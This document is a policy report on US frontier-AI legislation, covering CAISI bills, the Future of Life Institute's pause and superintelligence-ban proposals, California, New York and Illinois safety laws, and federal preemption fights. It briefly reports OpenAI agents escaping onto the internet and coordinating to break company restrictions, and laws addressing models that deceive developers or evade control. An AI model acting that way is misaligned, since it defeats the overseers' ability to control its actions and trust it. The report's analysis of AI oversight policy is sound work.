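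### What a statute would add

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect, since a secretary who disliked its mission would have to ask Congress to change the law. The effect on funding is less certain. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists $100 million a year, but this is an authorisation, which permits spending without providing the money. Appropriators could still give CAISI only $10 million, and they have often given NIST less than it asked for.

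Bullock, who writes for LawAI, puts more weight on the power to make rules. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they handle catastrophic risk, but a company can comply while disclosing very little. He cites xAI's brief and general framework as an example. Under GAAIA, Commerce could set a minimum quality for these frameworks, and CAISI could write conflict-of-interest rules for the private auditors who check them. He expects that without such rules, auditors would compete for clients by being undemanding.

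Neither GAAIA nor the FRONTIER Act would clearly let the government compel a company to provide a model for federal testing. GAAIA lists evaluations among CAISI's tasks, but it gives the right of access to auditors whom the developer hires and CAISI licenses. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach for the largest developers. CAISI's own tests would presumably still require the developer's consent.

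The main objection to turning a standards body into a regulator is that companies may stop confiding in it. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST partly because it does not enforce rules, and FAS made the same point in favour of the institute in July 2024. The technology companies that signed that month's letter were supporting a body that would write voluntary standards, so the letter is not evidence that they would accept one that licenses auditors.

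GAAIA's sponsors partly met this objection by taking CAISI out of NIST, which would protect NIST's reputation for neutrality but not CAISI's. A rival House bill, H.R. 9363, would keep CAISI inside NIST and rename it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", according to the House Science Committee's text. The FRONTIER Act's separate office might let CAISI remain a trusted voluntary tester. But developers would have to send incident reports to the official who writes their rules, which NASA's role in aviation was meant to avoid. This matters more for near misses and doubtful cases, where regulators depend on candour, than for serious incidents, which developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for hiding.

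It is also unclear whether Commerce would use the powers. Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies. Bullock still favours passing a suitably amended bill, so that the legal authority is ready if officials change their minds.

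### What can be traced to FAS

GAAIA's $100 million falls within the range that FAS's fellow proposed a year earlier, and both texts provide for special pay. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because the range was wide and agencies often ask for such pay. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft's CAISI provisions to the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose first version predates the memo. The fellow's more distinctive ideas, such as a director who advises the president and a highly secure computing facility, are missing from the summary of section 102.

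Public Knowledge has a much better claim than FAS to have changed the legislation. It opposed GAAIA because the draft would have displaced too many state laws, and the sponsors then narrowed that part. In a statement from her office, Trahan called the group's feedback "a big reason" for the strength of the FRONTIER Act. No sponsor is known to have given FAS similar credit for the CAISI provisions.

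FAS has claimed some influence on the executive branch, writing that a toolbox for buying AI in Trump's 2025 Action Plan "closely mirrors" one it had recommended. The claim may be right, but thousands of others also sent the White House ideas, and FAS did not show that officials used its own. FAS also published detailed plans for CAISI and helped to organise support for funding and a statute. Other groups share credit for the memos. Robusto (2024), in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, presented the incident proposal as ARI's work, and IAPS promotes the CAISI+ plan on its own website.

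## The Future of Life Institute and proposals to pause or ban superintelligence

FLI joined FAS in asking Congress to fund CAISI, but most of its requests to lawmakers go much further. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Developers were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the leading companies did not pause.

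Senator Mike Rounds asked three witnesses about the letter at a Senate armed services subcommittee hearing on 19 April 2023. All three opposed a pause, according to Defense Daily. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military, did not want to give up an early American lead. Josh Lospinoso, who ran a cybersecurity firm, expected adversaries to continue their work. RAND's Jason Matheny said it would be "close to impossible" to negotiate an international pause that anyone could verify.

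Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs, which Biden's order did six months later. RAND was already promoting the idea in public five months before Alstott's testimony. Later in the hearing, Matheny qualified his answer. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to improve their security before adversaries stole their models. This argument supports a domestic pause, which would not need China's agreement.

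### What FLI asks lawmakers to enact

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of forums on AI. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, told the forum of 24 October that many headlines had misunderstood the letter. He divided AI into three kinds: narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and superintelligence, which would far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks and which he considered uncontrollable. FLI wanted to stop only superintelligence. He asked Congress for five things:

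- Independent audits and licences before deployment, both for highly capable general-purpose systems and for narrow ones in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Developers would have to prove that their systems were suitable, and nobody could get a licence to develop uncontrollable AI until adequate safeguards existed.
- Compulsory cybersecurity standards, with registration for anyone who buys or rents a large amount of computing hardware or starts a large training run.
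- A central federal authority to regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies.
- Liability for harm caused by advanced general-purpose systems. Congress would make clear that Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, does not cover AI output.
- More federal money for research on safety and on measuring risk.

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (2023) backed a tiered federal licensing regime similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed. After Schumer's working group published its conclusions in May 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) responded with a longer set of recommendations that also covered export controls, autonomous weapons, open-source AI and deepfakes.

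FLI adapted its case to the Trump administration. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) groups the main demands under the heading of protecting the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI. The first is a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including any that could improve or copy themselves. FLI also asked for a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI, government visibility into superintelligent systems and vigorous antitrust enforcement. FLI's summary of the recommendations adds a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion. The submission's less ambitious requests included a whistleblower programme and compulsory reporting of security incidents.

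Trump later expressed some support for a "kill switch". The Future of Life Institute linked his support to alarm about what AI hacking could do to the financial system, and did not credit its own proposal for it.

In October 2025, FLI published a statement of about thirty words calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. People who agree on little else could sign the statement partly because it was short. It had no compute threshold, regulator or penalty, all of which a legislator would need to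 add.

### The two bills

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* a few weeks before FLI's statement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. When Sanders announced it earlier that month, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

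| | Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Sanders–Casar, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, for testing | 10^25 operations or more, for the pause |
| Meaning of superintelligence | AI with all three of: long autonomous operation; human-level or better performance at most tasks; a potential ability to modify itself and evade control | AI that either outperforms people at most tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
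| Forbidden acts | Releasing a covered model without taking part in federal testing | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or any system with a "precursor" trait |
| Regulator | Energy Department programme, for seven years unless renewed | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
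| Status | Referred to the Senate commerce committee | Introduced; not enacted |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers give the Energy Department whatever it needed for testing, including code, training data and model weights, but it would not ban superintelligence. To release a model, a developer would only have to take part in the testing, even if the model did badly on every test. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without breaking the release rule.

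Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, possibly including licences. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The department could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. This requirement avoids the broad delegation of power that critics disliked in CAIP's bill. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, shows no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

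Sanders and Casar would stop work on advanced systems immediately. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and that companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The proposal's threshold is about half the estimated computation behind GPT-4, the model FLI used as its threshold in 2023. By 2026, a pause at that level would also have covered some fairly old models.

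The ban on precursor traits is broader still. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. One trait is the ability to automate AI research, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions. Hawley and Blumenthal had treated self-modification as one of three characteristics a system must have to count as superintelligent, but under the newer bill, self-modification alone could put a developer in prison.

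### FLI's part in the bills

There is no good evidence that FLI drafted or advised on either bill. Sanders and Casar appear to have borrowed wording from Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Both phrases are in the 2025 bill, almost word for word. The bills may share an earlier source, but it was probably not Tegmark's statement, which set a higher threshold and used different wording.

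FLI called a 2026 proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, "groundbreaking". According to a summary from her office, the proposal included an Energy Department testing programme with the same name as the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. FLI therefore endorsed a package containing something very like their main idea, but this is not evidence that FLI helped to write their bill.

Sanders had his own reasons for wanting a pause. His earlier bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have halted data centre construction until Congress passed a law protecting workers, civil rights and humanity's future. According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he wrote to AI companies in August 2026 asking for a pause, citing reports that models had gone rogue and that researchers had used AI to develop new viruses.

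On 15 September, FLI hosted the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation where both Sanders and Bannon spoke, as AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reported. Sanders had announced his bill twelve days earlier. The event made opposition to superintelligence look less partisan, but the bill that followed had two progressive sponsors and faced a Republican Congress.

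FLI has much more money than a charity can legally spend on lobbying, and it cannot support or oppose candidates for office. Recommendations to the White House and open letters that take no position on specific legislation generally do not count toward the lobbying limit, and FLI has used both heavily.

### The case for a ban and the replies to it

Tegmark argued in 2023 that companies were trying to build superintelligence even though their own executives admitted it could kill everyone. He thought further work on existing AI could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet thought of, so the public would gain little by accepting the danger. He also warned the industry that a disaster could set AI back as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had set back nuclear power. By his account, more than 30 years passed before anyone got permission to build another American nuclear plant.

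Events in 2026 strengthened Tegmark's warning about control. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office reported in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. If companies cannot reliably control these systems, they have little reason to think they can control much stronger ones. Tegmark's claim about benefits has held up less well. Later models do research and write software far beyond what GPT-4 could manage, so a long halt in 2023 would have delayed substantial benefits, though FLI's letter asked for only six months.

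His definition of superintelligence also assumes part of what he needs to prove. Few people would defend building a machine that is uncontrollable by definition, but regulators would have the harder task of deciding in advance whether a particular system will be controllable. FLI would make the developer prove that it will be. This is reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible, but legislators still have to specify what counts as proof.

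Vague definitions are a serious problem in the Sanders–Casar bill because it carries prison sentences, which Reason notes apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. In their press release, the sponsors said current models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the banned traits. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but by the sponsors' description it would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. Hawley and Blumenthal's definitions are also loose. Their "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which covers many ordinary software faults. But that definition mostly determines what the government studies, so its vagueness does much less harm.

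Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republicans. The SAFE AI Act, a rival bill, would also limit automated AI research. The Sanders–Casar bill does not define recursive self-improvement, and a narrower ban would be easier to defend if it did.

In its letter, FLI asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify one. Tegmark's later proposal to register hardware and large training runs would help verify a pause inside the United States. For other countries, a July 2026 essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies disclosing everything except their model weights. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections. Inspectors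 could probably find a very large data centre, but they would have much more trouble telling whether a company was using an existing model to automate its research. A ban on precursor traits would therefore be harder to verify than a pause on large training runs.

Critics of a pause or ban object that the United States would give up its lead while China and others continued. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Tegmark replies that nobody wins by being first to build something uncontrollable. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel (2025), speaking as FLI's policy director, called the warning about surrendering to China an exaggeration that companies use in lobbying. Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate, but that does not make the warning false. An American ban that China ignored might be disastrous for the United States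 if the first country to build superintelligence could control it. But if nobody could control it, a Chinese programme would endanger everyone, and an American one would add to the danger.

Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements, but their domestic pause would not depend on reaching them. Casar acknowledged that some people object to this and answered that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address China.

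Some supporters of regulation worry that demands for a ban crowd out achievable rules. They have some evidence, since Green-Lowe met a cool reception in Congress whenever a ban came up. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that people following the negotiations thought only a different bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027.

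FLI and Encode Justice argued in 2023 that AI governance is "not zero-sum", meaning that rules for present harms can also reduce catastrophic risks. Brakel accused companies of drawing attention to minor issues to distract lawmakers from major ones. FLI also requests modest measures, such as incident reporting, that do not depend on a ban. A strict bill might help a moderate one by making it look like a compromise, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

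The congressional calendar was probably a bigger obstacle to Sanders's bill than the ban it proposed. When he announced the bill, the Senate had about eight session weeks left in the year, three of them before the midterm elections (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Members also had a budget bill and a war with Iran to deal with, and no committee seemed to be preparing even a hearing on the OpenAI agents.

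## State laws drafted with advocacy groups, from California to Illinois

Advocacy groups have had much more success in the states than in Congress. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed a safety law for frontier developers. Three advocacy groups sponsored California's law, and its text became the template for the other two laws. In June 2026, some of the same wording appeared in a House discussion draft.

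In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that brings a legislator the idea, often with draft text, and then finds witnesses and lobbies for votes. The legislator who introduces the bill, whom Congress would call the sponsor, is called its author. Legislative staff name the sponsors in their published analyses. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), for example, lists three groups under the heading "Source". Congress keeps no comparable record, so it is much easier to find out who was behind a bill in California. But the heading does not show who wrote each clause, and opponents may have supplied some of the final wording.

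### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. *SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's June 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The computing threshold was about ten times the computation behind the best models of the time.

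Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer would then have had to test the model and add safeguards, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, it would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

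The drafters evidently worked from Biden's executive order, using its training threshold and its definition of a large computing cluster, down to the network speed of 100 gigabits a second. But they went further than Biden on customer checks. Cluster operators would have had to check anyone, including Americans, who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. RAND's Jeff Alstott had recommended much the same thing in testimony in 2023, though the match is too general to show that the drafters used it.

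The attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

The rules on modified models were a weakness of the bill. The original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. The committee pointed out that OpenAI's models behave differently after retraining on as few as 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak. A developer could therefore be liable for a model that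 a stranger had made dangerous with a small amount of retraining. The committee wanted a new state body to adjust the threshold from 2027, but a threshold low enough to cover such changes would have made hobbyists subject to the rules for developers.

Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome, according to its *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). The shutdown rule was especially controversial. Critics sometimes overstated the bill's reach, since the shutdown rule did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded, and developers did not need a licence.

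The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

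The heavier duties in SB 1047 and the industry's opposition probably explain the veto better than his complaint about large models. A year later he signed a law that uses the same computing threshold and places its main duties only on companies with large revenues. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

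### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, based on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) compares the bill with the report in detail.

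The working group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from technologies such as search engines. SB 53 accordingly excludes harm caused by information a model provides if the public can already get that information elsewhere in much the same form.

The group focused mainly on transparency. It noted that the tobacco industry had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer, and argued that AI developers, too, know the most about their products' risks. Wiener turned the call for transparency into a duty to publish. The group also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, and SB 53 set up a similar reporting system.

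Wiener followed the report less closely on two points. The group wanted a way to update thresholds, and even to replace computation with another measure. Under SB 53, the state's technology department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The group also supported evaluations by outside experts, but SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used such evaluations.

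### What was left in SB 53

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported it and had published its own transparency proposal for legislators to use, so the three sponsors should not get all the credit for the bill's approach.

SB 53 has no shutdown rule or ban on releasing a dangerous model, and it does not require cluster operators to check their customers. Legislators weakened it further before the final vote. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee attributed these changes to opponents' concerns.

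Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

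All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a short report with each new model and tell the emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

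The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury, so a company could discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty under this law to report it. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 would have qualified.

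### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Encode supported it, but New York's bills have no equivalent of California's "Source" heading, so outside groups' contributions are harder to identify.

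New York's bill originally protected whistleblowers, required audits, and covered some cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones. CSIS thinks the drafters added the last provision because of R1, a powerful and reportedly inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The final act contained none of the three. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence." Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules.

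Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers do not need a yearly audit until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the rest of the act as closely following the California and New York laws.

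The Secure AI Project again supported the bill. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes its policy director, Scott Wisor, complaining that AI companies "grade their own homework". He expected that the companies might hire one of the four largest accounting firms as auditor. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments answered concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Another made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. These reports are fairly good evidence that an advocacy group and a developer both affected the text, though they do not show which of them asked for which change.

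A separate Illinois bill shows that legislators can copy one another directly. Its findings repeat California's almost word for word, with "General Assembly" in place of "Legislature". The same sentence in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) and the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly warns that smaller companies' models could become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

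### SB 53's wording in a federal draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put transparency duties for frontier developers in section 111 of their GAAIA discussion draft. The central duty in SB 53, as the Assembly committee describes it, is almost identical to the one in ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026):

| SB 53 | GAAIA, section 111 |
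| --- | --- |
| "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on a publicly available website" |

In both, these verbs apply to a "frontier AI framework". Bullock describes some of the section's provisions as "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) openly says that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The distinctive wording, the clear sequence of dates and the statement from the bill's own sponsor are much stronger evidence of borrowing than anything that connects FAS to the CAISI provisions. They show that the House drafters used California's law, but not that California's three sponsoring groups wrote the sentence.

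The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists several changes from the state laws in the federal draft. The draft would require developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which would close the largest gap in California's definition. But it leaves out deception by a model. It would also exempt frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which the state laws do not.

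| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | GAAIA draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 | Signed in July 2026 | Not introduced in this form |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Every six months |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days; accounts differ | 15 days |
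| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but narrower |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

Lawyers disagree about whether the federal penalties are tougher. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, considers the daily fine a vast increase over the state limits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a state might be able to punish several violations in one day. But for a single violation that lasted months, the federal fine would probably be far larger.

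The audits in GAAIA are a bigger change. Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own commitments, but a company can fully follow a weak safety plan. Under GAAIA, federally licensed auditors would also judge whether the commitments are good enough, an idea that Fathom had promoted in California's SB 813.

### How the state laws work so far

Only California's law has much of a record, and even that is limited. The emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents, which will omit companies' names, until January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time. Until then, outsiders can judge compliance mainly from the documents companies publish.

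Those documents vary widely, and Bullock thinks California has no realistic way to make the thinnest, such as xAI's, as detailed as other companies'. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to catastrophic risk but sets no minimum standard for that approach. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details, but they must generally explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

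The state also cannot easily tell which companies the law covers. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, counted only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That would leave out Anthropic and Google. The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used and outsiders have to estimate it. A company that did not disclose a training run just over the threshold might go unnoticed for some time.

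New York could do more than California because its financial regulator can write rules. But Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that the regulator could supervise software companies on the other side of the country as closely as the Commerce Department could. He has similar doubts about Illinois. Its law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but gives no agency explicit power to define these for AI safety. AI auditors have barely started to settle such standards, which financial auditors have had decades to develop.

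### Whether the groups gave up too much

The sponsoring groups gave up most of the powers that could have stopped a dangerous release, and the penalties shrank to a level that large developers can easily afford. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to SB 53's strictest duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. CSIS found that the state bills that became law mostly reflected what leading companies already did. If so, the laws may have changed those companies' behaviour very little.

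Putting existing practice into law still has some value. A company faces few consequences for breaking a voluntary promise, but a large developer that ignores its published framework now violates California law. A large developer also violates the law if it makes materially false statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The protection is limited, because a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But journalists, employees and legislators would at least know about the change.

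The groups also had little choice, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the much stronger bill they had persuaded the legislature to pass. The Center for AI Policy, which kept pushing for federal licensing, apparently never found a sponsor for its 2024 bill. SB 1047 may even have helped its successor, because the veto led Newsom to set up the working group, and its report gave legislators principles that he could hardly reject.

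Audit requirements are the best test of whether modest laws lead to stronger ones. Legislators dropped them in California and New York in 2025, but in 2026 Illinois adopted them and two members of Congress proposed a more demanding version. Companies had also changed their position. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 but did not join the industry's campaign against the Illinois bill. In June 2026 it proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Fatima Faisal Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan probably found it easier to agree on a draft because they had a tested text that large developers could accept.

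The state laws were not the only reason for this progress. Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill. Without them, Congress might have left SB 53's text alone. The drafters also chose to add audits and minimum standards, and later negotiators could remove them. If Congress kept only California's wording and overrode state laws on model development, as the draft would for three years, the whole country would get the weakest version of the policy and Illinois could not try a stronger one.

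## The campaigns over federal preemption of state AI laws

AI companies that disliked state rules could oppose them in each legislature, but they could also ask Congress to override them with federal law, which is known as preemption. From May 2025, supporters of preemption pursued it through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a bipartisan draft. Advocacy groups that had helped write laws in California and Illinois now had to defend them in Washington, mostly by keeping a preemption clause out of federal law.

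### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

The first and broadest attempt came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. It exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as fraud statutes that cover everyone whether or not they use AI. Bullock writes that it would have replaced the rest with "essentially nothing". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

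That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted for removal once he had clearly lost. But Republicans could have kept the moratorium without Democratic votes, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate and they had one. Seventeen Republican governors had written to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium, and their opposition was probably harder for Republican senators to ignore than a think tank's.

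Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill. State legislators and attorneys general objected once more, and the text that Congress released on 7 December 2025 did not mention state AI laws.

Four days later, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, then withhold some funding under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from the states that had them. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, since an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

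The order met immediate resistance. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to override state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The article says the administration's campaign had "stalled in the courts" by June 2026, but its examples, Weiser's threat and the objections to the commission, are not court rulings.

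In March 2026, the White House published recommendations to Congress that were milder than the moratorium. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and replace them with a light national standard, while leaving the states some authority. This left most of the dispute unresolved, because a company and a state attorney general would seldom agree on which burdens were undue.

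### What GAAIA's clause would have displaced

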